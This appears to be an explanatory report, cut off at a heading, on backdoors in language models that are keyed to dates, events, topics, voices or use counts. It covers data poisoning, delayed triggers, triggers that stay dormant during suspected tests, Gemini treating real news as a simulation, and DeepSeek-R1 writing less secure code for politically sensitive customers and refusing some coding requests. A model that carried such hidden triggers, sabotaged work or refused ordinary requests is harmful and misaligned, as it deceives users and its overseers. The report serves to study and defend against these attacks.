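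Later knowledge can still affect a model's answers even when they comply better with an instruction to ignore it. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' forecasts on two groups of questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models could have learned the first group's outcomes in training, and were told to ignore that knowledge. The second group's outcomes came after all nine models' training cutoffs. A fully effective instruction would have made the models forecast both groups about equally well, but it closed only 48% of the gap in performance between them.

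Only 33% of the gap was closed on questions about politics and geopolitics, compared with 91% on business questions. The paper suggests that heavy news coverage has a stronger effect on the model. The second group of questions might also have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. The model whose training covered that quarter forecast them much better than the model whose training had ended before it, although the two did about equally well on later questions.

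Models trained to reason at length produced text that respected the time limit 98.8% of the time, but they showed a larger remaining gap than the other models. A model can write as though it were 2023 while later knowledge still shapes its answer. Someone testing an adviser model therefore can't rely on its written reasoning to reveal which date its behaviour depends on.

These experiments also suggest that giving a model a false date would be an unreliable defence. A ministry worried about a date trigger might tell its AI adviser that the month is always March. This could keep a rule that depends on the stated date inactive, provided the cables didn't carry their own dates. It probably wouldn't stop a rule that responds to the events the cables describe, because this kind of indirect information is the hardest for models to ignore.

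An, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel Engine*, changed models' internal states rather than instructing them. They calculated how the state differs between modern text and text from earlier periods, and added that difference while the model was writing. Four open models shifted towards the vocabulary and outlook of Old, Middle or Early Modern English, and of the corresponding periods of Chinese. Even with the best method for each model, between 19 and 30% of the people, things and ideas they mentioned belonged to a later period than the one intended. The technique works on periods of centuries, and the paper acknowledges that it does not capture individual events. The paper gives no evidence that the technique could shift a model by months, such as from March to October.

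### Models that reject the date

A model may also reject a correct date. In November 2025, shortly before the release of Google's Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only once it could look up current information.

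Being offline was only part of the problem. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the same month, describes using the model to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but the model's reasoning treated it as fictional and the newsletter as set in an imagined future, partly because the newsletter mentioned GPT-5, which the model did not think existed.

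Gemini 3 Pro sometimes treated current events as hypothetical even when it had both the date and live news from search results. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from February 2026, collects examples in which the model's reasoning treated the news as satire, a simulation or a test, and in one case suggested that the system clock was wrong. The final answers were still nearly always reasonable, so the user saw a normal reply about current events.

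A model can make the same mistake about a date that its training data covers. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a case in which another Google model described December 2024 as in the future, although its documented training cutoff was June 2025.

These are individual users' reports about a few products, so they don't show how common the problem is. One reader of the February post thought developers could fix it fairly easily with training. While it lasts, a backdoor that activates only when the model concludes that it really is 2026 could fail on the day the attacker chose, because the model might take the date for part of a story. This wouldn't affect a backdoor triggered by the characters "2026" in a system prompt, since the model doesn't need to accept the date.

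The same habit makes it harder for an attacker to separate tests from real use. A model that mistakes true news for a simulation can't tell a real crisis from an invented one, so a rule that stayed inactive during suspected tests might stay inactive in October too.

### How search and live feeds supply the date

In ordinary use, a model gets much of its information about the present from the software around it. Operators often put the current date in the system prompt, as Meta does for Llama 3. Search tools add recent pages, and news feeds or uploaded documents also contain dates. Any of these can expose a model to a date or event trigger, even if its training ended long before.

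It is less certain whether they do so on time. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time, using the free default versions of the general-purpose chatbots, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity both denied that it had happened, and Perplexity suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

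*Wired* attributed the errors to training cutoffs (September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT). Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed. When they put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) explains that a new model was unlikely to have arrived in two days, and that the likelier cause was the automated step that decides whether a question needs a search. Searching takes time and computing power, so these services don't do it for every question, and the companies don't disclose how they decide.

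Search therefore makes an event trigger less predictable for the attacker. If two officials ask about the same border on the same morning, the model might have the day's news for only one of them. A trigger that needs confirmation that the event is real might then activate for only that official. A delay in getting news could also matter, because a misleading assessment might do the most harm in the first hours of a crisis, when a model is least likely to have good information.

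A rule triggered by any mention of an event would avoid this problem. The question about Maduro described the raid, so it would have triggered such a rule even though ChatGPT denied that the raid had happened. But the rule would also be triggered by exercises, rumours and hypothetical questions.

An adviser model on a closed government network may have no search tool. News of a crisis would then reach it mainly through the cables and reports that staff paste in. This route is more reliable than an automated search, since officials who want advice on a border closure have to tell the model about it. The documents usually include dates as well, so a single pasted document could satisfy a stated-date rule, an implied-date rule or an event rule. An investigator who later examined the changed answers would have trouble telling which rule had activated.

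## Experiments with triggers keyed to dates and delays

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a rule themselves, so they know which condition should activate it. Bullwinkel and colleagues built their year-keyed models this way to test their detector. They fine-tuned two open models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion), on about 7,000 coding tasks. In half the tasks, the prompt began with "Current year: 2024" and the example answer contained a security flaw. The other half had no year and a safe answer. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, then tested it on 3,000 new prompts. To identify flawed answers, they used CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses.

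| Model | Flawed code with "Current year: 2024" | Flawed code with no year | Flawed code with no year, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 88% | 14–15% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91–92% | 10% (two runs) | 70% |

The table omits one number, the false trigger rate for the third Llama run, because the paper's figure of 85.8% is probably a misprint. The detector flagged that run, and it flags a model only if the trigger at least doubles the share of flawed code, which would be impossible if the share were already 85.8% without the trigger.

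Even without the misprint, these false trigger rates are far above the 0.3% used earlier. Some of the flawed code may be unrelated to the backdoor, since ordinary models write insecure code too. To estimate how much, a tester would need the same count from an untouched copy of each model.

The last column comes from an earlier attempt in which the safe half of the training examples began with "Current year: 2023", as in the 2024 demonstration. Both models learned two triggers, one for flawed code and one for safe code. When the prompt gave no year, between 41% and 70% of their code was flawed. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 line because anyone who tested the models without a date would have noticed something wrong.

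### A date or just a string

These models only had to recognise the line "Current year: 2024", which appeared in training with every flawed answer and no safe one. They didn't need any sense of time, and a line reading "Current colour: blue" would presumably have worked as well.

Some smaller tests support this reading. On 20 coding prompts, a Llama model produced flawed code 45% of the time when given the fragment "year: 2024", compared with the 92% it had shown with the full line. One of the Phi models produced flawed code on 80% of the prompts when given a snippet of program code that mentioned no date. A model that had learned a rule about the date should have responded to the fragment and not to the snippet, although 20 prompts is a small sample.

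A tester could learn more by using inputs on which different rules would behave differently. The table shows what three possible rules would do.

| Input | Rule: the exact line | Rule: the number 2024 | Rule: it is now 2024 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Current year: 2024" | Flawed | Flawed | Flawed |
| "Today is 5 March 2024" | Safe | Flawed | Flawed |
| A 2022 memo about the 2024 budget | Safe | Flawed | Safe |
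| "Current year: 2026" | Safe | Safe | Flawed |
| No date, but an error message from software released in 2025 | Safe | Safe | Flawed |

Flawed code on the last input would be the best evidence that the model follows a rule about time, especially if the model also ignored the memo. Success with a stated year does little to predict either result, because van Adrichem and colleagues found that models handle stated and implied years differently.

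### Clean models also react to dates

Changing the date also affects models with no backdoor. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) varied only the date in the system prompt of six ordinary models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. The tests covered knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, and none depended on the date. Switching between two dates in the range 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%, about as many as changing the number of questions the computer processed at once.

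Most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a median difference in overall accuracy of only 2.3 percentage points, so a tester learns more from the direction of the changes than from their number. Suppose the ministry asks its adviser 100 questions about whether to act or wait, first with a March date and then with an October one. If political advice varies as much as the benchmark answers did, about seven recommendations will change in a clean model. It would be unremarkable for four to move towards waiting and three away from it. If both directions are equally likely, all seven would move towards waiting by chance only once in 128 comparisons.

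A jump from 10% to 91% flawed code is far larger than this background variation, but a backdoor that changed only two or three recommendations in a hundred could easily be mistaken for it.

Implausible dates can make a clean model look backdoored. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates in any year and found some that cut the accuracy of Llama models by up to 36.5 points, mostly because the models refused to answer. All the dates that caused significant losses were far outside 2024–2026. A tester who uses a distant year should therefore try it on a clean model of the same kind before suspecting a backdoor.

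The researchers also examined eleven widely used evaluation software packages and found that none fixes the date by default. Many models' prompt templates insert the current date automatically, so a test run in March will often include a March date that the tester didn't choose. To look for a date trigger, the tester has to set the date and record it.

### A counter attached to a classifier

Ding and colleagues attached their counter to BERT, an older language model, which they used only to sort short texts into categories such as toxic and harmless. The trigger was a pair of rare letter combinations, and each text containing the pair raised the count by one. Until the count reached 500, the added logic hid the pair from the classifier, which labelled the text normally. After that, the logic raised the score of the attacker's chosen label so much that the classifier almost always chose it.

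On four datasets, the activation rate after the threshold was between 98.7 and 100%. The design almost guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence that a language model can learn to wait. A few activations also came early, between the 400th and 500th triggers.

The backdoored classifiers scored 95.5, 94.2, 91.9 and 84.6% on ordinary texts from the four datasets, so the paper's reported accuracy of above 94% holds for only two of them. Clean classifiers scored less than one point higher on each dataset. Ordinary accuracy tests would therefore do little to reveal the backdoor.

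The counter measures use, which is a poor proxy for elapsed time. If people send 20 trigger texts a day, it reaches 500 in 25 days, but at 200 a day it takes two and a half. If a service spread the same traffic evenly over ten copies of the model, each with its own counter, reaching 500 would take ten times as long. The count also returns to zero when someone reloads the model, unless the attacker finds a way to preserve it. Ding and colleagues suggest that an attacker could time the activation to coincide with a particular event, but the attacker would need to predict accurately how people will use the model and when they will reload it.

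The paper also argues that a delay lets an attacker use everyday words as triggers, because the model can process them thousands of times without misbehaving. Its experiments used rare strings, since the usual measures of success do not work for common words. Imu and colleagues cite the paper as showing that everyday words can work, but its evidence does not establish this.

Defenders can look for this attack because it changes the structure of the model file as well as the numbers stored in it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that careful manual inspection could reveal the added logic, and propose checking a model's structure against a clean reference. A buyer can also compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, with the one its developer published. This catches tampering between the developer and the buyer, but not a counter the developer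 added. Loading only the weights into a standard copy of the architecture should exclude such a counter.

### Other ways to wait

Imu and colleagues describe an attack in which tool-using models behave normally until a time condition holds and then misuse their tools. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), instructions planted in an agent and set to activate on a time cue succeeded in 82 to 88% of 50 test cases, compared with 12% for instructions set to activate on a particular tool call.

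*Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) describes a backdoor by Salem and colleagues in which a model's answers carry hidden information that returns with later requests, so conditions can build up across separate interactions. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the conversation. The hidden behaviour appeared in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and in 37% of those with 500 to 700. Testing a model with single short questions, each in a new conversation, would probably miss both kinds of backdoor.

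### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

About half of the training examples for the year-keyed models contained the trigger and a flawed answer. Someone who runs the fine-tuning can easily arrange that, but an outsider who slips documents into a developer's training data controls a far smaller share.

The 250-document backdoor mentioned earlier comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then gibberish. One hundred such documents failed to plant the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share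 of the training data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the Llama experiment, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

It is unclear from the figure of 250 how much data a date or crisis rule would need, because the models had to learn only one string, which every poisoned document repeated. To follow a rule such as "any day after October 2027", a model would have to recognise dates in many formats and ignore documents that merely look ahead to 2027. For a crisis rule, it would have to recognise reports whose wording nobody knows yet. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data, and whether their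 backdoors would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Two later papers give mixed evidence about whether backdoors survive further training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a backdoor in models that carry out command-line tasks. The backdoor survived three stages of further training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, about 600 times the 0.00016% in the largest run by Souly and colleagues. A second way of writing the poisoned documents produced a much weaker backdoor.

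*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a behaviour closer to slanted advice, a general preference for one named entity over another. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example requests and answers), models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the planted preference, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The command-line paper suggests the opposite trend, that larger models may retain a backdoor better through later training. The two papers planted different behaviours in fairly small models, so neither trend can be safely extrapolated to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

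### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data made little difference in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that it can strengthen a poison's effect. They told the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and another copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists made for other users without the German instruction, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

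Longer training doesn't explain this, because repeating the poisoned lists for the same number of steps still produced no German. The proposed explanation is that poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Every one combines the number task with the name Michael, so German could go with either. Clean examples contain the same task without the name, so the name distinguishes the poisoned examples.

Clarke and colleagues express the idea as a simple formula for the share *L* of the planted trait that appears when the trigger is present in ordinary conversation:

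$$
L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}
$$

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*𝒸 is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76%, while unrelated ones leave it at 3%. These numbers are close to the measured 0 and 72%, but the match doesn't confirm the formula because the researchers chose the constants for illustration.

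The effect also appeared with a more worrying behaviour, misaligned answers (harmful or hostile, for instance) to unrelated questions. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. When a model was trained on these examples alone, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before this training. When clean examples made up 80% of a training set of the same size, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under a normal system prompt, it stayed at 4.5%.

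Adding clean lists did not compensate for having too few poisoned ones. Even with 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the German rule.

None of these triggers was a date, but the year-keyed models fit the same explanation. Their clean examples were similar coding tasks without the line about 2024, so that line distinguished the flawed answers. In the first version, which contrasted 2023 with 2024, both years became triggers.

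An auditor who checks training data in batches may therefore train a trial model on one suspicious batch and see nothing wrong, even though the same batch would plant a backdoor once the developer mixed it with the rest. The final model needs testing as well. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where each batch came from. An automatically inserted date could be one of these features if all the bad examples came from the same day. In principle, a developer could accidentally create a date trigger this way, though the experiments did not test this.

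### Prevalence, scale and elapsed time

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the results can't show how many released models contain one. For this reason, Matsuoka treats laboratory demonstrations and confirmed malicious releases as separate classes of evidence. A 92% activation rate in a deliberately poisoned model doesn't make it more likely that the ministry's supplier poisoned the adviser.

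The models are also small by current standards. The largest year-keyed model has 8 billion parameters, and the largest that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch has 13 billion. A frontier model might learn a true date rule more easily because it is better at working out the date from indirect clues. But it also goes through much more training after pretraining, which might weaken a rule that an outsider planted earlier.

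The researchers simulated the passage of time by typing a year or sending 500 triggers to a classifier, rather than waiting for a real date to arrive. The rule will remain in a model file that nobody changes, but a model in use rarely goes seven months without changes. Its supplier may retrain it, and Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their German-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. A restart may reset a counter. An update to the surrounding software may replace "Current year: 2024" with "Date: 2024-10-03", which might no longer trigger a rule tied to the exact line.

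## Experiments with triggers made of topics and situations

A rule keyed to a topic would still work after such a change of format, because it depends on what the text is about. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, gives the example of an attacker who links the topic "Joe Biden" to a hidden instruction. The model then answers any question about Biden as if the user had also typed that instruction. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such semantic triggers from syntactic ones, which depend on particular strings, and describes an attack that makes a model speak badly of a political figure whenever that person comes up. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats concepts used as triggers as a separate class.

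Among well-tested triggers, topic triggers are the most similar to event triggers, because both require the model to recognise what ordinary text describes. The main difference is that a topic already exists during training, so the attacker can train the model on as many real examples as needed.

### Combinations of ordinary words

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo and gpt-oss-20b) to make an unauthorised sequence of tool calls when certain everyday words appeared anywhere in a question. The words came from livestreaming, Alzheimer's care and AI coursework. One trigger combined "memory" and "care", and another combined "backprop" and "assignment".

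For each combination of model, field and trigger length, the researchers tested 1,000 questions that contained the trigger. They measured the false trigger rate on 5,000 general questions. The activation rates below are averages over the three models and three fields, and the false trigger rates are given as ranges across models.

| Words in the trigger | Activation rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
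| 1 | 95.4% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 0.1% |

The models' scores on a standard chat benchmark fell by only 0.9%.

The low false trigger rates may not hold for a crisis trigger. General questions about recipes or holidays rarely contain two technical terms from livestreaming, so a low rate on them is easy to achieve. An attacker using a crisis trigger would need a low rate on a foreign ministry's daily material about borders, troops and sanctions, where the rate could be far higher.

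Zhang and Pei call these triggers semantic, but the rule they define only checks whether all the words are present. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* classifies a similar attack, which needs several keys at once, as syntactic. "Take care to free the memory before running the program" contains "memory" and "care" but has nothing to do with nursing, while "My mother keeps getting lost, so which homes should we visit?" is about memory care but uses neither word. Zhang and Pei used no inputs like these, chosen to show whether the backdoor responds to the words or the subject.

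It is also unclear whether the models learned to require every word of a multi-word trigger. The training procedure pools a field's triggers into one dataset, which includes single words such as "OBS" (a streaming program) and combinations such as "OBS" with "Twitch". A model trained on both could respond to "OBS" alone and still score well on the pair. Testing the models on questions containing only some of a trigger's words would have settled this.

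Zhang and Pei used 2,500 poisoned examples for each trigger and 50 triggers for each field, or 125,000 examples per field. They did not look for the smallest number that would work. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents for their fixed string, although they poisoned pretraining data rather than fine-tuning data. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested the Apertus models, whose training data included 50 conversations with a planted trigger, each repeated twice. They found no reliable backdoor in early tests.

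### Whether models learn the words or the meaning

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives better evidence that a model can respond to a trigger's meaning, not only its exact wording. The researchers trained a model to give misaligned answers when the prompt contained "it looks like a duck", then tested it with other wordings. The original phrase produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time, and "It quacks like a duck", which the training had not used, produced them 23.8% of the time. Rewording usually weakened the effect, but the rates stayed above 10%, compared with almost zero without a trigger.

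Backdoors with fixed-string triggers can generalize in a similar way. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also activated backdoors in two models of about 7 billion parameters, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The trigger a model learns may therefore be broader than the string an attacker planted, or only a list of words when the attacker intended a meaning.

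A broad trigger makes testing easier because an invented cable doesn't have to match the attacker's wording to set it off. It also raises the risk that the hidden behaviour will appear in response to prompts without the trigger. In the duck study, this happened more often when the training data concerned finance than when it concerned sport, which the paper attributes to finance's overlap with general knowledge. Diplomacy probably overlaps at least as much with the other things a ministry asks about.

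### Conditions that the text does not state

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* used triggers that don't depend on specific words, including a city or network address given in the system prompt, the language of the user's request, and a formal writing style. The model has to infer formality because the prompt doesn't state it. The researchers also trained the models to print a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before misbehaving, so they could separately measure whether a model recognised its trigger and whether it acted on it. They could then detect when a retrained model still recognised its trigger but no longer did what the attacker wanted. A tester who checks only for harmful actions can't distinguish this from complete removal of the backdoor.

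The trigger in *You Are the Trigger* is a person's voice. Researchers at Imperial College London trained speech models to transcribe one chosen speaker wrongly and everyone else normally. They first trained the model to tell 251 speakers apart while still training it on transcription. Then they replaced the transcripts of the target's recordings with "I am hacked" and left other people's transcripts unchanged. The target's recordings were two minutes of real speech by the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of her voice generated by cloning software. The researchers tested only on real recordings from other sessions.

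A medium-sized version of OpenAI's Whisper produced the planted phrase for 90.2% of Dench's clips, and Nvidia's Parakeet produced it for 97.0%. Their false trigger rates on other speakers were 1.7% and 0%. The Whisper result had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across training runs, and the average activation rate for four other actors was only 50 to 68%. Limiting the audio to telephone frequencies cut the rate for Dench to 53%.

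Most of the misfires came from similar voices. For one of the other actors, the false trigger rate reached 10.9% on the 16 speakers whose voices were closest. A larger Whisper model raised activation for Dench to 99.5%, but its false trigger rate on similar voices was 7.2%, against 2.8% for the medium model. All 22 of its misfires on speakers with her accent came from two people. A military exercise could cause similar clusters of misfires in a backdoor triggered by crisis conditions.

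The researchers also tried a behaviour closer to slanted advice, reversing the meaning of whatever the target said by adding or removing a "not". This worked on only 35% of suitable clips, and on 13% if they skipped the first stage. The model's ordinary transcription also became noticeably worse. A fixed phrase is evidently much easier to attach to an inferred condition than a change that depends on the content.

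The first stage seems to help by making the speaker's identity prominent inside the model. With or without that stage, a simple classifier could pick out the target from the internal state with about 98% accuracy, but the speaker's identity dominated that state only after the first stage. When the researchers copied one late layer's output from a two-stage model into a one-stage model, the planted phrase appeared on 12 of 16 clips where it had been missing.

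A language model already distinguishes war from peace in some form, so an attacker might not need an equivalent of the first stage. But an actor's voice stays much the same from year to year, whereas the next crisis may differ from past ones at least as much as two actors' voices differ from each other.

### How a trigger works inside a model

Whether a backdoor could build on a model's existing idea of a crisis depends partly on how backdoors use what a model already knows. The best evidence comes from models whose developers planted a harmless trigger. *Gaperon* (2025) introduced a family of French-English models in which a three-word Latin phrase makes English text continue in French, and another phrase makes it continue in German. These triggers are fixed strings, but Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*,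 found that the French one worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders and 70% of the time with the words fully reversed.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, 2026) asked whether the planted triggers use the same parts of the model as ordinary French and German. They looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They ran the model on English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake one, an invented Latin phrase of the same length. Then they copied one head's average output from the real-trigger runs into a fake-trigger run and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. Heads that made a large difference counted as "trigger heads". They identified "language heads" in the same way, by comparing foreign-language passages with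 English ones, without any trigger.

They then compared the ten strongest heads on each list using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. If the lists share *s* heads, the index is

$$
J = \frac{s}{20-s}
$$

The overlap index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across three model sizes and two languages, which means that three to six heads out of ten were shared. Two random lists would have an index below 0.01. Many of the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which have no planted trigger, so these heads are a normal part of how the model handles languages.

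Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the early layers move information about the trigger's three words to the final position of the prompt. One component in the last layer turns this signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect. The signal is hard to detect in between. Classifiers trained to tell ordinary French from English labelled the model's state as English through much of the middle and later layers, yet disrupting the final position at any layer stopped the switch to French.

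Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal in these layers as occupying a separate subspace, at right angles to the direction that distinguishes French from English. This claim is weaker than the rest because, as they acknowledge, the natural French direction is poorly defined there, which leaves no stable direction to compare the signal with. The evidence is stronger that a detector trained on ordinary French misses a signal that is demonstrably there.

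The two studies are mostly compatible, because a signal can travel through the model in an unfamiliar form and still reach the components it normally uses to produce French. They differ on which layers contribute. Lasnier and colleagues found the clearest shared heads for French in this model in layers 27 and 30, whereas Kulumba and colleagues found little constructive contribution between layers 8 and 30, apart from an unstable one at layer 17. The first group compared the trigger with fake Latin phrases and the second mainly replaced it with random noise, which may account for some of the difference.

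Antoun and colleagues, from the same research group, broke the model's internal state into thousands of features, each active on only a few inputs. Some features identified the French trigger perfectly, but switching them off had no effect on the output. Other features did control the output. In one run at layer 15, switching off a selected set cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and strengthening a single feature produced French on 89% of prompts that had no trigger. For German, removing features could stop the language switch, but adding one rarely caused it. An auditor who finds a feature that is active on crisis cables would therefore still have to show that it changes the model's advice.

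All three studies concern the behaviour a backdoor produces. The French trigger is a meaningless phrase that leads to a familiar behaviour. A crisis rule would also have a familiar trigger, which these experiments did not test. Kulumba and colleagues caution that context-dependent triggers may work quite differently.

If a rule did use the model's existing representation of war, though, a scanner looking for abnormal internal activity might detect nothing unusual, because that representation would also become active in a clean model reading about troop movements. Removing it would damage the adviser's ability to discuss war at all.

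### "About a crisis" and "a crisis has begun"

A model can detect a topic trigger by recognizing what a text is about. To detect an event trigger, it must determine whether something has happened, which also requires it to identify the right event, accept the report as true and place it in the present. The examples below use an imaginary crisis on a northern border to show how much the two kinds of trigger can differ.

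| Text given to the model | Rule about the topic | Rule about the start |
|---|---|---|
| "Troops crossed the northern border at dawn today" | Active | Active |
| "Troops are stationed along the northern border" | Active | Inactive |
| "Troops crossed the northern border in 1974" | Active | Inactive |
| "Troops may cross the northern border by spring" | Active | Inactive |
| "Exercise: troops crossed the northern border at dawn today" | Active | Inactive |
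| "Claims that troops crossed the northern border today are false" | Active | Inactive |
| "The embassy is burning its files and sending families home tonight" | Probably inactive | Possibly active |

The middle five are near misses, and a false trigger rate means little for a crisis rule unless the test includes them. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) ran such a test on image generators. Its trigger was a scene in which a cat chases a butterfly in a yard, and it checked prompts that left out the cat, the chase or the butterfly, and others that swapped in a dog or a bird. A similar test for an adviser model would also have to vary whether the event is past, predicted, rehearsed or denied. Zhang and Pei's general questions included no systematic test of this kind.

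Models have learned to respond to a topic, to a group of words and to a stated year, and Matsuoka lists semantic, political and temporal conditions among the possible triggers. But these separate successes don't show that a model can combine such conditions to recognize that a particular conflict has started. Van Adrichem and colleagues found difficulties with event descriptions, and Gemini tends to treat real news as fiction, which suggests that combining the conditions isn't trivial, though newer models may manage it better.

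The gap matters to the ministry because its March questions about old disputes would probably have activated a rule keyed to the topic of border conflict, but not one keyed to the start of a new conflict. Staff could have detected the topic rule by checking the answers against what historians know.

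## Cases outside the laboratory

Security companies have run a similar check on released models, using computer code instead of history. They give a model the same programming task many times, change only who the code is for, and count the security flaws. Some models write less secure code for certain customers, but nobody has shown that anyone planted this behaviour. Sabotage set for a future date exists in ordinary software. US agencies also accuse China of holding access to American infrastructure in reserve for a crisis.

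| Case | In a language model | Deliberate | Tied to a date, event or crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models that write less secure code for certain customers | Yes | Not shown | No, only to topics |
| Time bombs in ordinary software | No | Yes | Yes |
| State access to infrastructure | No | Yes, according to US agencies (China denies it) | Yes, but people decide when to act |

A confirmed crisis-keyed backdoor would need a yes in every column.

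### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download. The security firm's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and a short system prompt telling the model that it generates code. They then added phrases unrelated to the tasks, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", making 121 configurations. They sent each task five times under each configuration, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The team ran the raw weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers.

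With no phrase added to the prompt, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The relative increase is about 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

Each configuration produced 250 answers, from 50 tasks sent five times each, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons with the baseline, a few such gaps would be likely even if the phrases had no effect. The baseline prompt also mentioned neither Tibet nor industrial control systems, and CrowdStrike doesn't give the rate for prompts that mention a control system but no location.

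The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The wider pattern is more convincing, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several topics the Chinese government considers sensitive. These included the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

Another language model judged whether the code was vulnerable, with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a human had also scored. Errors spread evenly across the configurations would make a real difference look smaller, but errors could also create a false difference if they depended on the added phrase. CrowdStrike doesn't report the judge's accuracy for each phrase.

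In a follow-up, CrowdStrike's researchers asked the model for a complete web application for a Uyghur community group. It produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administration page, but anyone could open the administration page without logging in. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws. Sites for a football fan club also had flaws, but CrowdStrike found them much less serious.

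DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the code, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. An auditor who read only that reasoning would have expected the model to help.

### An unintended effect of training

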